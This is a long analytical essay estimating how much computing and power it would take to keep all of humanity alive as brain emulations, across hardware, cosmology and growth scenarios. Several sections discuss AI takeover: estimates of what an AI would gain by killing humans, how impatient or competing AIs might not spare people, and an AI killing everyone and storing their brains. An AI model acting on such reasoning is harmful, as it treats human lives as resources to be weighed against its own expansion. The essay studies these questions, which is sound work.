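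If erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilization might save its energy until the universe has cooled. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that nobody has seen any aliens because advanced civilizations may be aestivating, or lying dormant through the hot period. The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 K, and as the universe expands it will cool to a floor of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K in 1.4 trillion years. Each joule would then be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures as today. At that temperature, the energy in the Earth's mass could support more computing than the energy in the whole observable universe could if a civilization used it now.

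The practical gain would be smaller, even if the argument is right. At the lowest temperature, a machine the size of a galaxy supercluster would take 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues thought it more realistic to work at 10^-8 K, a temperature the background radiation will reach in about 270 billion years. Each joule could then erase a few hundred million times as many bits as it can now.

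Bennett and colleagues argued that a civilization gains nothing by waiting while it still has unused matter within its reach. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his argument fairly. They objected to one of its hidden assumptions, that the entropy from erasing bits has to go into the background radiation. It can go into any system that is not already as disordered as it could be, and the present universe is full of such systems.

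Their simplest example has two bodies at different temperatures. An engine running between them produces work as heat flows from the hot one to the cold one. The work can power the erasure of bits, with the resulting entropy going into the colder body. This continues until the temperatures are equal, and the total number of bits erased is

(S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

where S is the combined entropy of the bodies at the start and S_max is their entropy at the end. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so the civilization can erase the same number of bits now as in a trillion years.

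Once all the matter has reached a single temperature, a civilization gains by waiting, because the only temperature difference left is between the matter and the sky, and it grows as the sky cools. If the civilization used this difference continuously, as soon as it appeared, it would get almost nothing. The number of bits it could erase at each step depends on the square of the temperature drop, and the squares of many small drops add up to much less than the square of one large drop. It would do better to insulate the matter and use the whole difference at the end. Bennett and colleagues add that even this can wait while unclaimed matter is left, because a civilization could use that matter to build containers that trap some of today's background radiation and serve as new reservoirs.

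Their reply assumes that the civilization can move heat around with almost no waste. Zeus, the Jupiter-sized radiator and the Dyson spheres all send their heat straight into the sky, the only thing Bennett and colleagues agree can use up future computing. A host that ran its uploads on stored fuel and cooled them this way could therefore get more computing from the fuel by waiting. A host living on sunlight would lose energy while it waited, because any light it did not catch would escape into space. But Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates less than a tenth of a percent of its mass over its lifetime, so the lost light would hardly matter if a civilization learned to convert the rest of the mass into energy.

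## The share of resources that humanity would take

If each mind needs 10^18 FLOP/s to run in real time, eight billion need 8 × 10^27 FLOP/s. The upkeep share is this total divided by the computing power a civilization's machines can supply. The table covers six machines and four kinds of mind: a distilled one at 10^15 FLOP/s, the five-compartment emulation at 10^18, the 2008 roadmap's electrophysiology level at 10^22, and a simulation of the chemistry at every synapse at 10^30. Where humanity would not fit on one machine, the entry is the number of machines of that type it would need.

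| Machine | Operations per second | 10^15 per mind | 10^18 per mind | 10^22 per mind | 10^30 per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus at 4 K | 2.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^-6 | 0.3% | 31 machines | 3 × 10^9 machines |
| Jupiter-sized ball at 300 K, 2026 AI hardware | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^-7 | 0.03% | 3 machines | 3 × 10^8 machines |
| Jupiter-sized ball at 300 K, Landauer limit | 10^38 | 8 × 10^-14 | 8 × 10^-11 | 8 × 10^-7 | 80 machines |
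| The Sun's whole output, 2026 AI hardware | 3.8 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^-14 | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-7 | 21 suns |
| Bostrom's planet-mass computer | 10^42 | 8 × 10^-18 | 8 × 10^-15 | 8 × 10^-11 | 0.8% |
| Dyson sphere at 300 K, Landauer limit | 1.7 × 10^45 | 5 × 10^-21 | 5 × 10^-18 | 5 × 10^-14 | 5 × 10^-6 |

Zeus and the two machines at the Landauer limit do irreversible computing and erase 100 bits per operation. The entries exclude the computing needed to run the virtual world. A simple world that ran on a single H100 would add about 0.1 percent to the figures in the 10^18 column and double those in the 10^15 column. Present prices suggest that a world would add 1 to 16 percent to the 10^18 column, which would make the figures in the 10^15 column roughly 11 to 160 times as large.

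The five-compartment emulation has the best-supported estimate of resource use, and by that estimate every machine in the table could run all of humanity. Humanity's share of Zeus's capacity would be equivalent to about $300 billion a year out of today's world economy. The equivalent would be $8,000 a year for the Jupiter-sized ball at the Landauer limit and a twentieth of a cent a year for the Dyson sphere.

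Humanity would take a relatively large share of Zeus's capacity because the planet is so cold. At 4 K, eight billion minds would release about 31 megawatts of heat, or about 0.3% of the 10,000 megawatts that Zeus can shed. Warming the planet to 300 K would cut the share to about 5 × 10^-9. Reversible computing would cut it further, to 2 × 10^-13, because Zeus could perform about 5 × 10^40 operations a second with one processor in each node that fits in its outer layer.

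In a post on his blog, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg gives the general formula for the largest solid computer that can cool through its surface alone:

R = 3σT^4/P

Here R is the radius, T is the highest temperature the machine can stand, P is the heat it produces per cubic metre, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. Ordinary matter melts above about 3,600 K. A ball of processors producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a little more than chips did when Sandberg wrote, would reach that temperature at a radius of 29 centimetres. A ball that produced heat as densely as a human brain could have a radius of two kilometres. The Jupiter-sized ball in the table stays at room temperature, so it can produce only about 0.00002 watts per cubic metre. Nearly all of its interior would have to be idle, or used for storage and wiring. Sandberg concludes that any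 planet-sized computer will either compute reversibly or consist mostly of storage.

Running reversible hardware slowly can greatly increase the total supply of computing. In the design Sandberg considers, slowing the gates to about 3 percent of full speed cuts the heat they give off to a thousandth. The ball of hardware can then be a thousand times as wide and do about 30 million times as much computing in total. A host with plenty of matter could reduce humanity's share by the same factor without making anyone's mind more efficient.

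The row for Bostrom's planet-mass computer applies to a planet's mass of matter spread out in space, but not to a solid planet doing irreversible computing.

### Measured in sunlight

A second way to work out the share is by energy. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the next table compares that with the power needed to sustain eight billion people in various ways.

| Use of the power | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
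|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that falls on the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Emulations on 20,000 H100-class chips each | 1.1 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^-10 |
| Emulations at Sharma's average for 2026 AI hardware | 8 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Food for eight billion biological bodies | 8 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-15 |
| Emulations as efficient as biological brains | 1.6 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^-16 |
| Emulations at the Landauer limit, 300 K | 2.3 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^-18 |

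On today's chips, the emulations would use about two-thirds as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. That is more than 5,000 times humanity's current power use, but only three ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The Landauer figure is slightly higher than the matching entry in the first table, because Wright's formula allows for the extra entropy that radiation carries away.

The power also determines the size of the radiators. Radiators at 300 K would need a surface about half as large as the Earth's to cool emulations on today's chips, an area the size of Russia at Sharma's average efficiency, and five square kilometres at the Landauer limit.

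The processors could be far smaller. Bostrom cites Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. Eight million of these, filling roughly eight cubic metres, could run all of humanity at 10^18 operations per second per mind. The design leaves out the power supply and cooling, and at the Landauer limit the computers would give off as much heat as a couple of large power stations produce in electricity.

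### Bodies and the planet under them

Uploading people would increase energy use at first. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and an emulation on today's chips would draw about 14 million. To match a body, a computer running a mind at 10^18 FLOP/s would have to perform 10^16 operations per joule, 10,000 times Sharma's average for 2026. A civilization that builds planet-sized computers has probably passed that level of efficiency, but the common assumption that uploads use less energy than bodies holds only if it has.

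The figure of 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, appears in If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. So does the comparison with sunlight: the Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. (The percentage they print next to it is a hundred times too high.)

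By these figures, leaving the Earth its sunlight takes over 200,000 times as much power as the 800 gigawatts people get from their food. Growing the food takes more power than it provides, because plants waste most of the light they receive. But even if crops turned only 1 percent of the light into food, they would need about 80 terawatts, or one two-thousandth of the Earth's sunlight. Nearly all the power reserved for biological humans would therefore go to keeping the oceans liquid and the climate stable rather than to growing food.

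Sparing the Earth also takes some engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a Dyson swarm can't just leave a hole for it. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap between them would drift away from it. The collectors also radiate heat, which would cook the Earth unless their builders aimed it elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think a civilization could probably solve both problems with some effort.

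Solid matter may be a better resource to count than sunlight, though, because a civilization building a swarm could run short of it first. Sandberg puts all the matter in the solar system outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium, at about 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms. The Earth's mass is 6 × 10^24 kilograms, so a civilization that left it alone would give up about 3.5 percent of its building material, but less than a billionth of the sunlight. Uploads would need far less matter. Eight cubic metres of diamond-like processors would weigh about 28 tonnes, and even with radiators, power plants and an archive many times heavier, they would take up a minute share of the total.

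### What other writers have estimated

The best-known calculation, by Bostrom, covers humanity's past. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second per brain. He gave the total as 10^33 to 10^36 operations for all the thinking humans have ever done. A planet-mass computer running at 10^42 operations a second could do this with less than a millionth of the operations it performs in one second.

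Bostrom's inputs multiply to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations, about fifteen times the total he gave. The first version of the paper, from 2001, makes the same multiplication error and also counts 3 million seconds in a year instead of about 31.5 million. Its total was 10^32 to 10^35 operations, which a planet-sized computer could perform in under 10^-7 seconds. With the correct total, the work would take at most about fifteen millionths of a second. The errors don't affect his argument, and he wrote that it would hold even if his estimate were off by several orders of magnitude.

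His total also gives the share of the computer's capacity that upkeep would take. A hundred billion lives of 50 years come to 5 × 10^12 years of experience, which eight billion people living in real time would accumulate in 625 years. Keeping that many minds running therefore takes as much computation as simulating all of human history once every 625 years. At 10^18 operations a second per mind, the planet-mass computer would finish each simulation in about 0.15 milliseconds, which is 8 × 10^-15 of 625 years, the same share as in the table.

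Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard derived a far more extreme figure from the quantum limit on how fast matter can compute. They assumed a civilization could reach a billionth of that limit. A computer with the mass of a single brain, 1.4 kilograms, could then run 1.4 × 10^25 brains in real time at 10^16 operations a second each. All of humanity would use about 6 × 10^-16 of its capacity. Their calculation leaves out heat. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off about 4 × 10^20 watts, more than ten times what the Jupiter-sized ball can shed.

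Sharma found that, with existing hardware and 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, the Sun's output could support the equivalent of 3.8 × 10^22 human brains. Humanity's share would then be 2 × 10^-13. The first table's figure for the same hardware is a hundred times higher because it is based on 10^18 FLOP/s per mind. Sharma warns that his brain-equivalents are a unit of comparison and that emulating a brain would have requirements he does not consider.

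The figures cited most often in arguments about AI are guesses. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that if AI systems seized power, keeping people alive by preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people in some kind of shelter while industry wrecked the planet would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or even less. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

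Greenblatt thinks that sparing people would reduce an AI's resources mainly by delaying it, so he based these numbers on delay rather than on the computing a mind needs. An AI that avoids killing people has to expand its industry a little more carefully, and he guesses that this would slow it down by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year. During any delay, the expansion of the universe carries some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. This happens over something like ten billion years, so a year's delay should lose very roughly one part in ten billion of what is reachable, and a month's delay about one part in a hundred billion. Both agree with his "less than a billionth". A loss of a trillionth would correspond to a delay of about four days.

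AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He expected the largest part of that gain to come from avoiding a delay, which he thought was more likely to be a month than a year. His range covers biological people on a planet that stays habitable, not uploads, though its low end reaches the figure Greenblatt gives for uploads.

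The shares in the tables are fractions of one planet or one star, while these guesses are fractions of everything an expanding civilization might ever use. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes supposes that a billion galaxies are within reach. If each has a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of the total is a hundred million stars. Running eight billion uploads on 2026 hardware would take 2 × 10^-11 of one star. Nearly all of the trillionth must therefore come from something other than running the uploads, such as the time it takes to scan everyone. Better estimates of how much computing a mind needs would hardly change that share.

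### What moves the answer

The upkeep share is a product of a few numbers divided by another product, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the share tenfold. The uncertainty in the share therefore depends on how wrong each number could be.

The level of detail matters most, since the four kinds of mind in the first table span a factor of 10^15. The size of the machine comes next. The Sun gives off about 14 million times as much power as a Jupiter-sized ball can shed at room temperature. The efficiency of the hardware matters nearly as much, because a computer at the Landauer limit that erased 100 bits per operation would do 3.5 million times as many operations per joule as Sharma's average for 2026. If each multiplication erased thousands of bits, that advantage would shrink by a factor of about 30. The number of people hardly matters, since ten billion instead of eight would raise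 the share by only a quarter.

Sharma puts the combined uncertainty in his estimates at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for his purpose, because he measures computing in units of a brain's rough processing speed and assumes present hardware. An estimate for emulated people in a distant civilization is far more uncertain, because both the computing each person needs and the hardware are unknown.

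If humanity used no more than 1 percent of the supply, each mind could take up to about 10^26 FLOP/s on the Jupiter-sized ball at the Landauer limit, enough for the roadmap's metabolome level, at 10^25. On the same ball with 2026 hardware, each mind could take up to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just enough for a model with 500 compartments per neuron. On Zeus at 4 K, the figure is about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and running all of humanity on the 500-compartment model would take 9 percent of the machine.

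Four combinations defeat the claim, or come close:

- **Molecular detail with anything less than a very good star-sized machine.** At 10^30 FLOP/s per mind, humanity would need 80 Jupiter-sized balls at the Landauer limit, or 21 suns with present hardware. It would fit in Bostrom's planet-mass computer, but 0.8 percent is a lot to call negligible.
- **Electrophysiology on a single planet with poor hardware or poor cooling.** At 10^22 FLOP/s, eight billion minds would fill three Jupiter-sized balls using 2026 chips, or 31 copies of Zeus.
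- **Present chips and only a planet's worth of power.** A civilization using 10^16 watts would spend 80 percent of it on the uploads at Sharma's average efficiency. If each mind took 20,000 H100s, the uploads would need eleven times its entire supply.
- **Generous private worlds.** If every resident had a thousand fully emulated companions running all the time, humanity would need three copies of Zeus, or about 30 percent of the Jupiter-sized ball with 2026 hardware.

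Most of these pair an advanced technology with a backward one. It would be odd for a civilization to cover a planet in computers and still use 2026 chips, and the owners of Zeus could solve their problem by warming it up. The third is harder to dismiss, because a civilization could quite easily have the power of a planet and the ability to upload people before it had much better chips. The first would be the most serious, since engineering can't help if a person depends on the chemistry of every synapse. Few researchers expect that, but nobody has ruled it out.

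The claim holds even with large errors in the estimates if the civilization is advanced in every respect. With a Dyson sphere and computers at the Landauer limit, even minds that each need 10^30 FLOP/s would together take only five millionths of the supply.

### Whether operations are the right thing to divide

Dividing total computing by the computing per mind may be too simple. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), from the research organization Rethink Priorities, estimates how many AI systems with person-like traits might exist by 2050. Shiller criticizes earlier writers, including Bostrom and Carlsmith, for dividing total computing by a benchmark, but then does the same "in the absence of any better strategy".

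His main objection is that the same amount of computing could run one enormously complicated mind or a vast number of simple ones. The benchmarks he considers range from 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, for a small language model, to 10^15 for a whole human brain, so the number of minds a given computer could run varies about 700-fold depending on the benchmark. The benchmarks are also easy to get wrong. By the rule he uses, a language model with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^13 operations to process 100 words or word fragments, but he lists 8 × 10^14.

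This objection has less force against an upkeep share. Shiller has to decide what counts as one mind before he can count them, but here the number of people is given. The figure of 10^18 FLOP/s also comes from adding up the steps of a particular program, so it measures the computation that program needs, whatever one thinks a mind is. The objection applies more strongly to the 10^15 column, which uses Carlsmith's estimate for matching what a brain can do. Shiller uses the same estimate, and nobody has shown that this much computation is enough to run a person.

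Shiller also objects that operations are not all alike. Nvidia's B200 chip performs about 450 times as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones, but each 4-bit operation does less useful work. Graphics chips are fast only when they can apply the same step to a lot of data at once. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, and their reliance on the exact timing of signals is awkward to translate into it. Memory also limits what a chip can do, and most chips spend much of their time running far below their top speed.

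These problems affect the upkeep share. Dividing 10^18 operations per second by the peak speed of an H100 suggests that each mind needs 1,000 chips, but holding a mind in memory takes 20,000. An estimate based on speed alone would therefore make the share look twenty times too small.

For present hardware, comparing watts is safer because the 14 megawatts per mind include the chips needed only for their memory. This check isn't possible for a machine at the Landauer limit, because nobody knows how much energy it would spend on moving data. With an error of twentyfold, or even a thousandfold, humanity would still take less than a ten-millionth of the Jupiter-sized ball at 10^18 FLOP/s per mind, but such an error would rule out Zeus at 4 K.

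## How the share changes over time

The shares calculated so far assume that the civilization has finished building its machines. Before then, running everyone would take more computing than exists. Afterwards, the share could stay tiny for as long as the machines last, or climb back to 100 percent within a human lifetime if the emulated people multiply.

### The first emulations

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent in speed to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which covers sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to 8 January and reports that the chips need over 10 gigawatts. If each emulated mind needs 20,000 H100s, all these chips could run about 750 minds. This estimate is rough, partly because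 the chip count doesn't account for differences in memory.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it would end the year at about 45 million H100s, enough for 2,250 people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected growth of 2.25 times a year, which implies about 40 million H100s, enough for 2,000 people.

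Emulating eight billion people would take 1.6 × 10^14 H100s, ten million times the January stock. In theory, fourteen more years of tripling would produce that many. But on present chips the emulations would use two-thirds as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, so either chips would have to become far more energy-efficient or the power would have to come from space. Until then, any host has to choose which people to run.

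### Scanning everyone

Scanning each person is also a large physical job. In the most promising method, technicians cut the brain into about 1.2 million cubes a millimetre wide and embed each in a gel that swells in water, stretching the tissue at least 16-fold in every direction. At that size, a whole brain would fill about five cubic metres, and ordinary light microscopes could resolve its synapses. Technicians then stain the proteins and photograph everything. Each cube takes about an hour and a half of labour spread over four or five days, most of which is spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in.

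Scanning one brain in a year this way would take 1,000 to 2,000 workers and about 16,000 microscopes, whose parts would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion in total. This assumes a microscope that combines the speed of one existing design with the resolution of another. The best published method as it stands would need 900,000 microscopes.

A civilization could scan faster by building more microscopes, but the chemistry would still take at least several weeks. Scanning also has to destroy the brain. Functional MRI works on living people, but its resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre is thousands of times too coarse. Two-photon microscopes resolve much finer detail, but only to a depth of about a millimetre.

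At $1 billion each, scanning eight billion people would cost $8 × 10^18, or more than 70,000 years of the world's present economic output. In practice, the total would be much lower. A microscope that lasts five years can scan five brains, which cuts the cost of equipment per person by 80 percent. Robots could take over the labour. The rules of learning have to be found only once, which might cost $100 million to $10 billion, or at most about a dollar a person.

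If machines can also build the microscopes, the dollar figure means little, and matter and energy are better measures. Scanning everyone within ten years would take about 1.3 × 10^13 microscopes, or 1,600 per person. If each weighed 100 kilograms, together they would use four billionths of the mass of Mercury. If each drew a kilowatt, one person's scan would take 16 megawatts for a year, close to the 14 megawatts needed to run that person's mind on today's chips. Scanning everyone would use about as much energy as the Sun puts out in a hundredth of a second. A civilization with a Dyson swarm could supply this easily, but one still living on a single planet could not.

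The first human scan also involves delays that more money can't shorten. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can study how they learn, and researchers would want to emulate a mouse successfully before they cut up a human brain. Even if a superhuman AI did all the thinking, the first human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year.

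### What a delay costs

Sparing people also slows an AI's expansion a little, and Greenblatt estimated the resulting loss using a rough guess at how fast galaxies become unreachable. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that rate more carefully. The region that a signal sent today could still reach, which he called the affectable universe, has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies.

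The radius shrinks by about one light year per year, on a map that leaves out the stretching of space. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is

3 ÷ (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. That is about three galaxies a year. A month's delay loses one part in 60 billion.

Delaying expansion by even a month would lose a host far more energy than the upkeep uses. Ord puts the power of all the starlight in the affectable universe at 4 × 10^46 watts. Running eight billion people on today's chips would take 3 × 10^-30 of it. A month's delay would lose about 6 × 10^18 times as much as this upkeep, and a year's delay 7 × 10^19 times as much. For a host that expects to use everything it can reach, permanent upkeep would take as much as it would lose by waiting less than half a trillionth of a second. If such a host left humanity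 the Sun's entire output after launching its ships, the loss would equal a delay of about 1.5 milliseconds.

During the early growth of industry, upkeep slows growth because power used for people can't be used to build more power stations. If a host devotes a fraction f of its output to people throughout a growth phase of T years, the phase lasts at most about fT years longer. Over 30 years, devoting 1 percent would add less than four months, and devoting a millionth would add about a quarter of an hour. A host that waited until it was richer to upload everyone would be delayed even less, provided it kept their bodies alive in the meantime.

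Ord does not think the lost galaxies are a reason to hurry. A delay of a million years would lose only 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years about 2 percent. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in five billion. Slower ships reach fewer galaxies, but a delay reduces that number by about the same proportion. All this depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, the limits Ord describes may not apply.

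*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists cases in which a short delay would matter much more. One is an impatient AI, which values resources less the later they arrive. Greenblatt thinks a slight wish to keep people alive may not be enough if a month's delay loses the AI much more than a millionth of what it cares about. An AI that discounted the future by just 0.0012 percent a year would lose a millionth to a month's delay. At 1 percent a year, a low rate by human standards, it would lose nearly a thousandth, about 50 million times the loss from the shrinking of the reachable universe over the same month. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to seize power, because much of what they want would lose its value before they had finished. They would also be more willing to strike deals with people.

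In the other case, several AIs are competing to expand and can't agree to slow down, so any that stops to protect people may fall behind the rest. How far it falls behind depends on how fast industry can grow.

### From one planet to many galaxies

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how long automated machines would take to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. The estimate starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. It assumes that a tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material off the planet, half of the material is usable, and each batch takes five years to become working collectors in orbit. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Under these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

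The result depends heavily on the five-year cycle. If the machines could turn rock into collectors in six months, the whole job would probably take only a few years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the completed swarm's power would be enough to launch small self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach.

Under their assumptions, the swarm's power doubles about every seven months on average. An AI that fell a month behind its rivals would always have about 10 percent less capacity than they did. A month's delay could therefore decide a race, even though an AI with no competitors would lose almost nothing by it.

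The early stages do not have to harm the Earth. The swarm uses only half of Mercury, and the Earth's sunlight would hardly change for about the first 27 years. But in the last few years, it would drop towards zero unless the builders kept a path clear for it.

To keep the Earth lit, collectors at Mercury's distance would have to let through far more light than the Earth receives, because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. At that distance, the beam that lights the Earth is about 860,000 kilometres across. A hole of that size would let out 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's output, some 30,000 times as much as falls on the Earth, though collectors farther out could catch the light that misses the Earth. To avoid moving collectors aside as the Earth went round, the builders could leave a permanent gap in the plane of its orbit, but this would let out 0.7 percent of the Sun's light.

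The next table shows how the share falls as a civilization grows. For everything larger than a planet, it uses Ord's extension of the Kardashev scale.

| Power available | Watts | Share for eight billion emulations on 2026 chips | Share for the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, January 2026 | 10^10 | 11 million times the supply | – |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 65% | 100% |
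| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^-10 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^-21 | 4 × 10^-21 |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 3 × 10^-30 | 4 × 10^-30 |

The last column includes only the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This is close to the power the emulations need only because 2026 chips are so inefficient.

In an online debate about whether an AI would spare humanity, one participant suggested that the AI's gain from killing people would shrink in a similar way. It would be large during a takeover and while the AI was building its swarm, about 10^-12 once the swarm was finished, and about 10^-35 for an AI that spanned the galaxy. That pattern is plausible, but both numbers look too small. The Earth's sunlight alone makes up a share of the Sun's output several hundred times the first figure, and a share of the galaxy's starlight about 10^14 times the second.

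The early stages are the hardest for people, because supporting them then takes the largest share of an AI's resources. An AI that would readily give up a billionth of its resources first has to keep people alive through a period when they need a far larger fraction. The hardest stages are over by the time the Earth's sunlight becomes an issue, because the AI then has nearly all the power of a star.

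### Preserving people to revive them later

An AI could avoid using most of the resources needed early on by killing everyone and keeping their brains. For a young civilization, preserving brains with chemicals or cold takes far fewer resources than scanning them. Eight billion brains would fit in a cube about 210 metres on a side. The AI could use the Earth however it liked and scan the brains decades later, when the microscopes and computers needed would take up almost none of its resources.

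People would be dead throughout that time. They would depend on the AI's plans staying the same, since nobody would be left to complain if it never scanned them. The preservation might also lose some detail that turned out to matter, and there would be no living brains to check against. Greenblatt counts uploading as death for anyone who would object to it even after careful thought, so by that standard a successful revival would not save them.

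A middle option is to move people off the Earth alive. One informal estimate is that a space station with an apartment for everyone would need 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, or about 125 cubic metres per person. That total is a billionth of the Earth's volume. The station would take up more resources than a store of preserved brains, but far fewer than leaving the planet alone. An AI would have to build it before making the Earth uninhabitable.

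### Forty-seven doublings

A fixed population of eight billion emulated people uses a smaller share of the civilization's computing power as the civilization grows. But the population may not stay at eight billion. Copying a mind takes only as long as copying a file and finding the hardware to run it, and the copy is already an educated adult. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that population changes that would take biological humans centuries could happen within a small part of one lifetime.

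Upkeep takes 8 × 10^-15 of Bostrom's planet-mass computer. The number of doublings that would fill the machine is

log2(1 ÷ (8 × 10^-15)) ≈ 46.8

so 47 doublings would more than use it up. There would then be about 10^24 people. If the population doubled every year, this would take 47 years. Doubling every 25 years, which is growth of 2.8 percent a year, would take about 1,170 years.

A rising standard of living has the same effect. If nobody makes copies but each person's use of computing grows by 2 percent a year, as they move to richer virtual worlds or acquire more intelligent companions, humanity would use all of the machine's capacity in about 1,640 years.

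People may also want to live faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could eventually think thousands or millions of times faster than biological humans. They count this as a benefit to the person, who gets many more years of experience in each calendar year. Since the cost is roughly proportional to speed until the technology nears its limits, a thousandfold speed-up uses ten of the 47 doublings, and a millionfold one uses at least 20. Faster minds can also multiply faster. At a thousandfold speed-up, a family that doubles every 25 years of its own time doubles every nine calendar days.

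| What grows | Time to fill the planet-mass computer |
|---|---|
| Population doubles every year | 47 years |
| Population doubles every 25 years | 1,170 years |
| Use per person grows 2% a year, no copying | 1,640 years |
| Population doubles every 25 years and use per person grows 2% a year | 680 years |
| Everyone runs at 1,000 times real time and the population doubles every 25 years of their own time | 11 months |

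Starting from a smaller share delays the limit surprisingly little. At the Landauer limit, people would use 5 × 10^-18 of a Dyson sphere's power, a share that could double about 57 times before reaching the whole. At one doubling every 25 years, ten extra doublings add only 250 years. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates that the Sun's power could support about 2 × 10^19 biological humans, which is 31 doublings from today's population. Newberry also quotes Bostrom's estimates that the reachable universe has room for at least 10^35 biological lives, or 10^58 if people can be digital. That increase by a factor of 10^23 amounts to 76 doublings.

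Expanding into space can't solve the problem either. If a civilization spreads in every direction at nearly the speed of light, the volume it controls grows with the cube of time, so after t years that volume is growing at a rate of 3/t per year. A population that doubles every 25 years would be growing faster than this after 108 years, and one that doubles every year would be after a little more than four. Eventually the supply stops growing altogether. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years our group of 55 galaxies will be cut off from all the others, and people living there will have only the resources within it.

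A small minority could eventually fill the planet-mass computer even if most emulated people never wanted a copy, as may happen given that biological birth rates have fallen in rich countries. If one person in a million started a line of copies that doubled every 25 years and nobody else made any copies, the computer would fill only 20 doublings, or 500 years, later than if everyone had copied themselves at that rate.

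### Hanson's argument about wages

Work could give people a reason to make copies even if they had no wish for company. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a contract lawyer who has become an upload and is neutral about whether there should be more people like her. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy's earnings would give it a life worth living. The copy could even start with a loan for its hardware, as long as it earned enough to repay the loan and still be glad to exist.

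The same reasoning applies to each further copy, which adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wages. Copying stops only when the wage has fallen to the least that this lawyer would accept for a copy. Even if only a few uploads think this way, the one willing to accept the lowest wage for its copies sets the wage for everyone in the profession. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one person.

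Hanson then argued that the minimum itself would fall. Uploads who value life even when it is hard and short would make more copies and pass on their values almost exactly. Lenders would look for them because they are the most likely to repay. Hanson expected selection to remove any spending that didn't make uploads more productive, but he didn't expect it to make them as poor as possible, since a line that copied itself recklessly would lose out over time to one that invested.

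Total wealth would rise throughout, so people who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer. Hanson advised his readers to own assets and not to rely on wages. He also opposed delaying the technology, because if computers were very cheap by the time the first people uploaded, billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance.

The argument assumes that human-level AI is harder to build than an upload, but the opposite now looks true. At present prices, an hour of an emulated professional's time would cost around $40,000, compared with perhaps $200 for the biological original, and AI programs can do a growing range of work for much less than either. Few people would lend money to copy a lawyer under these conditions. The pressure on wages remains, because AI programs can copy themselves too. Shulman and Bostrom expect that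 if hardware and digital minds multiply until wages barely cover the cost of running another mind, humans may be unable to live on their earnings. Obsolete digital minds would have the same problem, and emulated humans are likely to become obsolete.

In a civilization run by AI, emulated people would therefore probably live off their property or an allowance. Hanson's economic reason for copying would no longer apply, since an extra person would earn nothing. People could still want copies for personal reasons, and an allowance could give them another reason if each copy received its own.

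### Rules for dividing the supply

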